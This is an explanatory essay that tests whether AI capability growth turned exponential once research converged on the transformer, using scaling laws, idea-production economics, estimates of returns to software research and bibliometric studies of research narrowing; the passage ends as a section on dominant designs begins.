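# Does AI Capability Growth Turn Exponential Once Research Converges on Shared Methods?

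## Where does the claim come from, and what do its terms mean?

Researchers in artificial intelligence used to work in separate fields, such as translation, image recognition, speech and robotics, with different techniques and little to discuss with one another. Since about 2017, most have adopted the same neural-network design, the transformer, and train it in broadly the same way, with pretraining on very large amounts of data followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. People disagree about how these shared methods affect the speed of progress. Some think they turned slow progress in many fields into a single exponential trend, while others expect a settled design to yield small refinements and then a plateau.

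The exponential view reached a large public in March 2023 through *The AI Dilemma*, a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology. The Center says the talk has drawn 3.6 million views. Harris and Raskin argue, roughly, that the old disciplines were so far apart that specialists in one could not read another's papers, and each made gains of perhaps 2 or 3% in its own area. In their account, the transformer then made it possible to treat almost anything as a kind of language, including images, sound, brain scans and DNA. An advance in one part of AI therefore became an advance in every part, and "everyone's contributing to one curve". Later in the talk they go further and describe a "double exponential", because AI systems can now produce training data and faster code for AI systems.

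Much of this appeared earlier in a December 2021 Twitter thread by Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, about what he called the consolidation of AI. He recalled that vision, speech, language and reinforcement learning had been separate fields when he started out, and observed that all of them now used nearly the same transformer, which takes about 200 lines of code. Ideas could therefore spread quickly from one area to the rest. The talk resembles the thread so closely that it may well have drawn on it. But Karpathy gave no growth rate and did not claim that progress had become exponential.

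A few months before the thread, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) had made an academic version of the claim in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, calling it "homogenization". They wrote that almost all of the best language systems were now adapted from one of a few large models, so any improvement in those models could benefit the whole field at once. They also saw this as a liability, since every adapted system may inherit the same flaws. Their history complicates the talk's date, because although the transformer appeared in 2017, they put the change in how language researchers worked at around 2019, and vision followed later still. We should therefore expect any jump in the speed of progress to be spread over several years.

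So the convergence is fairly well documented. Whether exponential growth follows from it is contested, and that is hard to assess without knowing what has converged and what is supposed to be growing.

### How a transformer works

A neural network turns an input into a prediction using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network built for machine translation. Most earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence word by word, and each step could start only after the previous one finished. The transformer does not use recurrence. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, and adds information about the token's position to that vector.

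The central operation is self-attention. For every token the network computes three further vectors, known as a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens in the sequence, which gives a score for how relevant each of them is. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to mix the values into a new vector for the token. In symbols:

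Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the whole sequence, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?* illustrates the benefit with an owl that spies a squirrel: "It tried to grab it with its talons". A network that looks only at neighbouring words has trouble telling which animal each pronoun refers to, but one that relates every word to every other can work it out.

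The second benefit, which probably mattered more for what came later, is that a chip can process all positions at the same time during training, since none has to wait for the previous one. The larger of the two original models trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors and beat the best published English-to-German systems. Bommasani and colleagues name better chips, more data and this fit with parallel hardware as three things that made much larger models possible.

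The formula doesn't refer to words, so a transformer can process anything that can be written as a sequence of tokens. This is the sense in which "everything is language".

- **Images.** The vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, by default 16 pixels on a side, and treats each patch as a token. A picture 128 pixels square becomes a sequence of 64.
- **Sound.** *AudioLM* (2022) uses three parts: a tokenizer that compresses a recording into a much shorter sequence of discrete tokens, a transformer that predicts the next ones, and a detokenizer that turns the predictions back into a waveform. The compression matters because the cost of self-attention grows with the square of the sequence's length.
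- **Actions.** Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained a network named Gato on 604 tasks. Button presses in a video game are already whole numbers. For the forces in a robot's joints, the researchers rounded each value to one of 1,024 levels and gave each level its own token.

Gato is a very literal case of "one model for everything". A single set of parameters captions images, chats, plays Atari games and stacks blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of its tasks. The single-task agents that produced its Atari training data outperformed it on those games, though, so fitting many tasks into one format does not guarantee better performance on each of them.

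The slogan also leaves out the work of fitting the shared core to each kind of data. Sound, unlike text, does not come in discrete symbols, and *Generative Audio Language Modeling with Continuous-valued Tokens and Masked Next-Token Prediction* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem particular to audio. The researchers kept the transformer but predicted continuous values instead of discrete tokens, and improved on an earlier discrete system by 20% and 40% on two standard measures of quality. So each kind of data still needs its own front end and back end, and specialists still gain a good deal by improving them.

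The core is also not quite identical everywhere. *Foundation Transformers* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) announced "a big convergence of model architectures", but language, vision and speech researchers were still using different variants, which the paper aimed to replace with one. Quanta Magazine reported that the top image classifier at the start of 2022 was a hybrid of the transformer and the older convolutional design, which applies small filters across a picture. "One architecture" is therefore best read as one family of closely related designs.

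### Pretraining, loss, compute and scaling laws

Pretraining means training a network on a general task before adapting it to the tasks people want done. For language models, the general task is usually to predict the next token. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label the training data, which can include much of the internet. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts a task, and training makes the behavior that earned rewards more likely.

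Loss is a measure of error, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. For next-token prediction, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39, one half gives 0.69, and a probability of one gives zero.

Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates training compute as six FLOP per parameter per token. Gato had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on roughly 520 billion tokens, so its training took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about 160 times what Vaswani and colleagues estimated for their larger translation model five years earlier.

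A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how loss falls as compute, data and model size grow. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss L followed a power law in compute C:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

With an exponent this small, improvement takes a lot of compute. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 0.966, a cut of a little over 3%, and ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute (2²⁰), if the law held that far. The finding was important because the pattern was regular over some eight orders of magnitude in compute, and because the shape of the network had little effect, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40. For a lab deciding how to spend its money, this was an argument for making the existing design bigger.

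Kaplan and colleagues add that the trend must flatten eventually, since loss cannot fall below zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, builds the flattening in with a floor, L∞, which no amount of compute gets below:

L(C) = L∞ + a · C^(−α)

It treats such a law as a local fit, whose slope can differ from one regime to another, and not as a theorem.

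People often cite scaling laws in arguments about exponential progress, but these laws relate loss to resources and contain no time variable. To get a curve over time, one has to add how fast the resources grow and how fast researchers find ways to do more with them. One also has to decide how much a given drop in loss matters, because a 3% reduction might be invisible to users or might determine whether code runs.

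For that reason, most of the evidence on speed uses measures closer to what people want from AI. The two that matter most here are the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which an AI system should succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. The ECI, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks, which are standardized tests for AI systems, into a single score for each model.

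### Shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time stays constant. In superexponential growth the percentage rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The talk's "double exponential" is an extreme case of this. An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, passes an inflection point and levels off towards a ceiling.

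The table shows an invented example of each. All four start at 1 and reach 2 after a year. In the superexponential row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The S-curve has a ceiling of 20.

| Shape | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Superexponential | 1 | 2 | 4.3 | 10.4 | 28.8 | 95.6 |
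| S-curve | 1 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 13.8 |

The last three rows are still close after two years, and noise in the measurements could easily make one look like another, but after five years they are far apart. In the superexponential row, the first doubling takes 1 year, the second 0.9 and the third 0.81, so an infinite number of doublings fits into ten years. No real quantity can do that, so a trend of this kind has to break down at some point, however well it fits the data so far.

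The shape of the growth curve also depends on the measure. A benchmark scored from 0 to 100% has to level off as scores approach the maximum, so Epoch AI fits an S-curve to each benchmark, with the model's ECI on the horizontal axis. The ECI has no ceiling and its scale is linear, which according to Epoch AI means that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The same run of models could therefore trace an S-curve on one test, a straight line on the ECI and an exponential in time horizon, so a claim that AI capability is growing exponentially is incomplete unless it specifies the quantity.

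### Why "incremental" and "exponential" are not opposites

The talk sets incremental gains of 2 or 3% against an exponential curve. But "incremental" describes the size of the steps and "exponential" the shape of the path, and small steps can make an exponential path. Something that improves by 3% every year, each time on top of the previous year's level, is growing exponentially. Its doubling time is

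ln 2 / ln 1.03 ≈ 23 years.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, found that this measure had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Doubling every seven months means growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year (2 to the power 12/7). Both curves are exponential but grow at different rates.

How often the gains come matters as much as their size. A 3% gain every month compounds to 43% a year and doubles the total in under two years, although each paper would look incremental. It is also unclear what the talk's percentages measure. If they are points on a benchmark, a three-point rise from 90% to 93% removes nearly a third of the remaining errors, which many researchers would call a big step.

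The claim that progress goes "from incremental to exponential" cannot be tested as it stands, because a field's progress could have been both all along. Harris and Raskin could still be right about the speed. Three narrower questions can be tested, and they are easiest to picture on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where exponential growth is a straight line.

- **Did convergence raise the growth rate?** If it did, the line should get steeper around the years when the fields adopted the transformer, roughly 2018 to 2021, and the change should be due to the shared methods and not just to more money and chips arriving at the same time.
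- **Does the rate itself keep rising?** Then the line should go on bending upwards. This is what the "double exponential" requires, and it is a much stronger claim than a single increase in speed.
- **How long can growth last?** Training needs chips, electricity, data and researchers, and none of these can multiply forever. The disagreement is over when the line bends down and how far AI will have got by then.

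The answers can differ. For example, someone could consistently believe that the shared methods raised the growth rate once, that the rate has been steady since, and that it will fall within the decade.

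## Can shared methods by themselves make progress accelerate?

Shared methods could speed up research most directly through spillovers, the benefits that work in one field brings to others. Karpathy and the talk's speaker both had this mechanism in mind.

Fields share tools as well. A routine that computes self-attention faster on a graphics processor lowers costs in every field that uses self-attention, and a company that designs a chip for the same calculation can spread the design cost over all of them. People can also move between fields more easily, because someone who has trained large language models already knows much of what a speech or robotics group needs. Each group can therefore hire from a bigger pool.

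Predictable returns may matter even more, since they affect how much money comes in. With a scaling law like the one Kaplan and colleagues fitted, a lab can estimate how much a bigger training run will reduce the loss before it pays for the run. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet GPT-3 could hold a coherent conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. An investor who expects that pattern to repeat has a good reason to fund the next model.

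Spillovers, common tools and mobile staff probably have some effect on the pace of progress. They help a given amount of research produce more progress, while investment increases the amount of research, and that difference matters a lot for how long a speed-up can last.

### A model of pooling

A small invented model gives a sense of how much pooling could do. Suppose there are n fields, and each improves by a rate r every year through its own work. A share t of each other field's gain carries over. Then every field grows at

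g = r(1 + t(n − 1))

Take five fields that each manage 3% a year alone. With continuous growth, the doubling time is ln 2 / g.

| Share that carries over (t) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 23 years |
| 0.3 | 6.6% | 10.5 years |
| 1 | 15% | 4.6 years |

So pooling can make progress much faster, but it raises the growth rate only once. While fields are still adopting the common design, t rises and the line on a logarithmic chart bends upwards, so for a few years pooling could easily be mistaken for continuing acceleration. Once every field has adopted the design, the growth rate stays constant and the line is straight again.

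The speedup is also limited, because n fields that share methods can multiply the rate of progress by at most n. If each field gained 3% a year on its own, it would take about 40 fields to match the seven-month doubling of METR's time horizon, even if every gain carried over to all the others. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that pooling small gains is not the main reason for growth that fast.

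The model makes the optimistic assumptions that no two fields ever make the same discovery and that a field can keep finding 3% a year forever with the same number of researchers. Growth economists have a standard way of relaxing both assumptions.

### The knowledge production function

Economists often describe research with an equation that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, trace to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. In one common notation it reads

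dA/dt = θ R^λ A^φ

The left-hand side is the speed at which technology improves. On the right:

- **A** is the level of technology, for example how much a program can do with a given amount of compute.
- **R** is research effort, for example the number of researchers.
- **θ** (theta) is a constant for how productive research is in general.
- **λ** (lambda) describes what happens when more people work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. At λ = 0.5 they make only 41% more, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
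- **φ** (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is positive if earlier results help researchers find the next ones, and negative if the main effect is that the easy discoveries have gone.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, θ R^λ A^(φ−1). At φ = 1 the last factor disappears, and a constant research effort yields constant percentage growth. This is what the pooling model assumes. If φ is below 1, every advance makes the next percentage point harder to get, and growth slows unless research effort rises. When effort grows at a steady rate g_R, growth in technology settles where the two forces balance:

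g_A = λ g_R / (1 − φ)

The constant θ does not appear in this formula, so if spillovers and common tools work by raising θ, they do not change the long-run growth rate. They do speed up growth temporarily, and they leave technology at a higher level than it would otherwise have reached.

The burst can be big. In another invented example, research effort grows by 20% a year, λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.2, so technology grows by 15% a year. Pooling five fields then immediately multiplies θ by five, the maximum possible for that many fields.

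| Years after pooling | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Before | 15% |
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 16% |

Technology eventually becomes about 7.5 times as advanced as it would have been without pooling, but its growth rate returns to 15%. Extrapolating from the first two years would therefore greatly overestimate the level of technology in the tenth. If φ were closer to 1, the burst would last longer, and it would be hard to distinguish from a permanent change in the growth rate using only a few years of data.

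The gains from borrowing a leader's methods fade in much the same way. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other in AI. The follower does its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by adopting the leader's methods. Borrowing supplies 81% of its progress at the start, but this contribution shrinks with the gap, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. Gan fitted these figures to a scenario rather than measuring them. A field that adopted the transformer late may have followed a similar pattern, gaining quickly at first from years of accumulated methods and then having only new methods left to borrow.

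Convergence might also change λ and φ, which would have more lasting effects because both appear in the long-run formula. In the example above, raising φ from 0.2 to 0.5 would lift long-run growth from 15% to 24%.

It is unclear whether shared methods raise or lower λ and φ. If a thousand teams work on one design, many will try the same idea in the same month, which lowers λ, but shared code and tests make it easier to see what others have already done. For φ, researchers can build on far more of each other's results when everyone uses the same parts, but a single design has a limited number of easy improvements, and more researchers will use them up sooner. Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews of studies from outside AI, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort at any one time and only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas. If AI resembles those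 cases, duplicated work is the bigger concern.

### Moore's law as an exponential that needed ever more researchers

The formula allows exponential growth to continue for decades while each researcher achieves less and less. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) looks for this pattern by splitting growth into two factors, the number of researchers and the productivity of each. Its most striking example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chip density. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which means the workforce grew by between 6 and 7% a year. A logarithmic chart of chip density is a nearly straight line and doesn't show this increase in research effort.

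A steady exponential in AI doesn't by itself show that the shared design is producing it, because a design with falling returns could produce the same trend in a rapidly growing industry. Spending and staffing in AI have grown greatly since 2017, partly because the returns looked predictable, so investment may account for much of the progress that people credit to spillovers.

Moore's law still reflects good returns to research, though. Density doubled about every two years, or roughly 35% a year, so each 1% increase in researchers came with about a 5% increase in density. Erdil and colleagues call the ratio λ/(1 − φ) the "returns to research effort", and the simplest way to estimate it is to divide the growth rate of density or productivity by the growth rate of research effort. This crude method gives about five for chips. For the whole US economy it gives only 0.27, because productivity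 grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15%.

Such figures may not be reliable. Research effort and productivity in the US data rise so closely together, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data help separate λ from φ about as much as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, at the usual level of significance, that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Much of the difficulty is in deciding which researchers to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but it drew on work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to build a series that covered all of it. AI has a severe form of the same problem because advances now come from so many places.

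### When technology supplies the research effort

Up to this point research effort has come from outside the model, as it does when companies hire people. Now suppose that AI systems do the research, and that effort rises in proportion to the level of technology, so R = cA for some constant c. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ+φ)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

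g_A = θ c^λ A^(λ+φ−1)

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the exponent, λ + φ. If it is above 1, the growth rate rises as technology improves, and progress keeps accelerating. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls. As long as φ is below 1, λ + φ > 1 is equivalent to the returns to research, λ/(1 − φ), exceeding 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(1−λ−φ) times as long as the previous one. At λ + φ = 1.15, each doubling takes about 10% less time than the last. With the values from the earlier example, 0.6 and 0.2, each takes 15% longer, even though machines are doing all the research. A feedback loop therefore accelerates progress only if it is strong enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of the problems.

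The talk's "double exponential" requires this condition, and sharing an architecture is not enough to meet it. Spillovers raise θ, which does not affect whether the exponent is positive. Shared methods can help indirectly, by changing λ or φ, or by making it easier to build systems that do research. A system built on the same transformer architecture as a translation system can also write the code for the next experiment, and AI systems already do some of this work. But that acceleration would come from automated research, and it might have happened with several architectures too.

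Better AI can also increase research effort by bringing in more revenue, part of which companies spend on research. If effort grows as A^γ, the condition becomes λγ + φ > 1. With λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.2, γ has to be above 1.33, so a 10% improvement in technology would have to attract more than 13% extra research effort. This might well happen during an investment boom, but it cannot continue indefinitely, because spending on AI cannot keep outgrowing the economy that pays for it unless AI makes the economy itself grow much faster.

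Erdil and colleagues work through that last possibility in a simple model where output pays for capital and capital does the research. The returns to research then only have to exceed 1 − α, rather than one, where α is the exponent on capital in the production of output. If α were a third, returns of 0.67 would be enough. The threshold therefore depends on how much of the economy is part of the feedback loop.

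### Estimates of the returns to software research

For AI, the interesting quantity is the returns to research on software, which here means everything apart from the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data. Erdil and colleagues estimated these returns for five kinds of program. SAT solvers check whether a logical formula can be true, linear programming finds the best option under a set of constraints, and sample efficiency in reinforcement learning means how little practice a system needs.

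| Area | Period | Returns (best or median estimate) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (the Stockfish program) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, sample efficiency | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

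The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals. Most of the central estimates are above one, but the whole interval is above one only for SAT solvers.

Chess has by far the best data. The researchers had 255 measurements of how much less computation newer versions of Stockfish need for the same playing strength, and they measured effort by the number of tests the project ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first by the second gives returns of 2.4. Fitting the full equation gives 0.83. These results differ by a factor of three and fall on opposite sides of the threshold of one, which is a good reason to be careful with the many estimates that rest on division alone. The fitted figure is the better one, but even it is not significantly below one.

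Each of the other rows rests on only a single average doubling time, a count of authors who had published on the subject, and deliberately vague starting assumptions about λ and φ. The figure for SAT solvers combines the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a statement in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. With one data point per area, we cannot check whether the equation fits. We also cannot tell whether returns changed when computer vision moved to the transformer, which is what we would most like to know here.

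Eth and Davidson put most weight on language models. They cite estimates that training efficiency doubles about every eight months and the cost efficiency of running a model about every four, and settle on a doubling time of roughly six months for both. They conclude that software is probably improving faster than the number of researchers is growing, which would put returns above one. They also note that a survey of algorithms of all kinds found almost no improvement on large problems in close to half of the families it covered, which is some reason not to assume that fast progress is normal for software.

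*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) contains the most detailed attempt at a numerical estimate for AI. Davidson and Houlden imagine that AI has fully taken over AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. They start with the estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times.

| Consideration | Running estimate |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
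| Efficient training also makes better models possible | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar work add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever bigger machines to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Improvements get scarcer as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final value is above one, but several of the steps are each large enough to change that. Without the doubling for better models, it would be about 0.6. That doubling is a judgement between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this uncertainty, giving a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and a probability of about 60% that progress would speed up. The 60% is the share of the range that lies above one on a logarithmic scale, so it adds no evidence beyond the range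 itself.

The middle of their range does not imply very explosive growth either. With returns of 1.2 and their median values for the other parameters, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before. They also assume that returns fall as software approaches its limits, so on their median guess progress stops accelerating and starts to slow after efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten. The big jump in their scenario comes earlier, when very many automated researchers start work at once. That is more like the burst from pooling than a rate that keeps rising.

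Other forecasts reuse the same few numbers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its estimate of software returns, 1.25, from Erdil and colleagues, and allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in how quickly improvements get harder to find. Because such models share inputs, agreement between two of them that returns are somewhat above one is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates.

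It is also unclear what it means for AI software to double. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into one capability scale, on which the best models gain a steady 0.55 points or so a year. If A in the equation is that score, its growth rate falls every year, but if A is a quantity that doubles with each fixed gain in the score, its growth rate is constant. The feedback loop depends on research effort, so Davidson and Houlden count software as doubled when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. This definition seems right, but nobody can measure it directly, and most of the guesswork in their adjustments comes from converting efficiency into it.

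The calculation also assumes that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of machines to run experiments on. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input can replace another. Davidson and Houlden assume a value of one, which lets research effort grow without limit as AI labour multiplies, even with the same chips. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated 0.7 to 0.8 for American research between 1968 and 2019, measuring output by patent applications. When the elasticity is below one, the scarce input limits total research effort. At 0.75, if labour and equipment start with equal weight, adding labour without adding equipment raises research effort at most eightfold. Growth would then slow again for any φ below 1, however good the initial returns.

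Patents across the whole American economy are weak evidence about AI laboratories, where better algorithms can reduce the compute that experiments need. Eth and Davidson rely on that possibility when they argue that a fixed stock of chips need not stop the acceleration. If each experiment needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many. But this helps only if the informative experiments need less compute, and tests of a new training method may have to be about as large as the models the lab wants to improve.

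## How narrow has AI research become, and does that slow it down?

Researchers who share a design may overlook better alternatives, duplicate work, and run out of easy improvements. How serious these problems are depends partly on how narrow AI research has become, which several groups have tried to estimate from published papers.

### Measuring the diversity of research

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, downloaded 1.84 million papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, usually before peer review. They picked out the papers on AI and ran the abstracts through a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together. It found 750 groups, and the researchers kept the 557 specific enough to be useful. They then measured diversity in three ways.

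- **Balance** describes how evenly the topics share the research. One version is the Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. It is highest when all topics are equally popular.
- **Rao-Stirling diversity** also takes account of how different the topics are. It is Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ, where the sum runs over all i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between two topics. Topics that often appear in the same papers have a small distance.
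- **Weitzman diversity** adds up distances between topics and ignores their shares, so a topic with three papers counts as much as one with three thousand.

An example shows how the measures differ. Suppose half of a field's papers are about transformers and half are about recurrent networks, and the distance between the two methods is 0.2. Rao-Stirling diversity is then 0.1. If logic-based methods, at a distance of 0.9 from transformers, replaced recurrent networks, Rao-Stirling diversity would rise to 0.45 and balance would stay the same. If transformers then grew to 98% of the papers, Rao-Stirling diversity would drop to about 0.04 and balance would also drop, but Weitzman diversity would not change.

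In the real data, balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012, when deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) was spreading to new applications, then stagnated from 2017. Weitzman diversity levelled off earlier in some versions and rose until about 2019 in another. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different definition of AI, a different topic model and an equal number of papers from each year. The plateau mostly remained, though a few versions showed a decline.

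The data end in August 2020. Up to then, they provide good evidence of a plateau but only weak evidence of a decline. Few researchers had adopted the transformer by 2017, so it cannot have started the plateau, and deep learning in general is a more likely cause.

Klinger and colleagues also compared companies with universities. In random samples of 1,000 papers, those with a company author were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and faster computation, while academics did relatively more on health and ethics. The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. In a regression on 188 of them that controlled for the number of papers each published, 13 of the 18 estimates of the company effect were not statistically distinguishable from zero, and three suggested that companies were more diverse.

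Elite universities such as MIT and Stanford had some of the narrowest research, though the estimates have wide margins of error. These universities work closely with companies, and 60% of company papers had a university co-author, so the main divide may be between a well-connected elite and everyone else, rather than between business and academia. Company papers also received about twice as many citations as others, even after adjustment for year and topic. Companies could narrow the whole field through this influence, but citations alone do not show that other researchers changed direction because of company papers.

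### Has the field narrowed since 2020?

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, studied about 440,000 computer science papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, they drew 100,000 random pairs of papers and measured the distance between the technical terms in each pair, from 0 (the same terms in the same proportions) to 1 (no terms in common). The average distance fell almost linearly in computer science but barely changed in mathematics and physics. Their fitted slopes imply a total fall of about 0.016, which is small in absolute terms, but the average always stays close to 1 because two random papers share so few terms.

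The fall slowed slightly after 2022, so ChatGPT's arrival did not accelerate it. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the fall to computer scientists converging on deep learning and generative AI. But the average could have fallen just because more computer scientists moved into AI, even if AI research itself became more varied.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, looked at AI alone, using 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. In 2025, 3,720 did, nearly a fifth of that year's total. They conclude that research is concentrating on fewer themes, most of all at ACL, a conference on language processing. They counted papers by topic but did not calculate a diversity index, so we can't tell from their work whether the plateau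 of 2017 to 2020 has become a decline.

The amount of work on a topic can hold steady or grow even as its share shrinks, as Klinger and colleagues acknowledge, because the number of researchers has grown so much. The five conferences accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. Papers without a language-model keyword nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, to about 16,000. The number of reinforcement learning papers grew almost ninefold from 2017 to 2025, and their share stayed at about 6%.

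At the language conferences, though, other work has also shrunk in absolute terms. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) counts papers that mention at least one language model by name or type. At EMNLP, another large language conference, their share rose from 45% in 2020 to 84% in 2023. The number of papers without such a mention fell from 413 to 170, even though the conference grew. Some of that work may have moved elsewhere. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) reports that language researchers now publish 31% of their papers at general machine-learning conferences, up from about 4%.

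Research on classical machine learning may have shrunk as well. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) finds fewer papers on classical inference, graph learning and some other topics in 2022–2024 than in 2019–2021. But Khanbayov and Kurban found steady growth in papers on graph neural networks, so the result seems to depend on which conferences and labels a study uses.

Absolute effort outside the mainstream has therefore grown in AI as a whole, if "mainstream" means language models. Whether it has also grown outside transformer research is untested, because a paper on robotics or image generation may use a transformer without listing it as a keyword.

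### How similar language models have become

The published designs of language models give a more direct picture of convergence. Take 53 well-known transformer language models from June 2017 to December 2025, most of which have public descriptions. Fifteen came out before Meta's LLaMA of February 2023, and 38 came out with or after it. LLaMA combined three components that nearly all later models use in some form:

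- **RMSNorm** rescales the numbers passing through the network, which keeps training stable.
- **Rotary position embedding** rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. How well a query matches a key then depends on how far apart the two tokens are.
- **SwiGLU** is part of the processing between attention steps. It uses one set of numbers to control how much of another set gets through.

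| Component | Models before LLaMA (15) | LLaMA and later (38) |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 2 | 34 |
| Rotary position embedding | 3 | 38 |
| SwiGLU | 1 | 32 |

The original transformer had none of the three. Developers kept its self-attention and general layout but replaced many of the smaller parts, so even a settled architecture left room for a lot of change.

The agreement is weaker evidence of quality than it appears. Many developers copied LLaMA, and some of the 38 models are closely related, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which have the same architecture. Also, once programmers have written fast routines for the common components, a lab that prefers something else has to write its own or accept slower training. Because all 53 models are transformers, the comparison cannot show how well other architectures might do.

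The largest remaining differences are in mixture-of-experts models. These contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so the model can have far more parameters without a matching rise in computation per token. None of the models before LLaMA worked this way, but 9 of the 15 from 2025 did. Those 9 had anywhere from 16 to 384 experts, so developers had not settled on one layout.

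State-space models depart further from the transformer. They read a sequence step by step and carry forward a compact summary, so doubling the length of a text doubles the computation, whereas it quadruples the computation for self-attention. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 3 papers on state-space models in 2023 and 42 in 2025, but those 42 were only 0.2% of that year's papers. Some developers use hybrids, such as AI21's Jamba, released in 2024, which mixes state-space layers with self-attention.

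Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, are less of an exception than their paper count suggests. They went from almost no papers before 2021 to about 2,100 in 2025, but diffusion is a way of training a network and generating output, and the network itself is often a transformer. Research can therefore become more varied in its methods while the architecture stays the same.

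### Why a settled design might bring smaller steps

In 1978 William Abernathy and James Utterback argued that firms in a young industry compete over what the product should be, as early car makers did with steam, electric and petrol engines. In their account, once one design becomes dominant, firms compete mostly over how cheaply and reliably they can make it. This favours large companies, and major changes to the product become rare.

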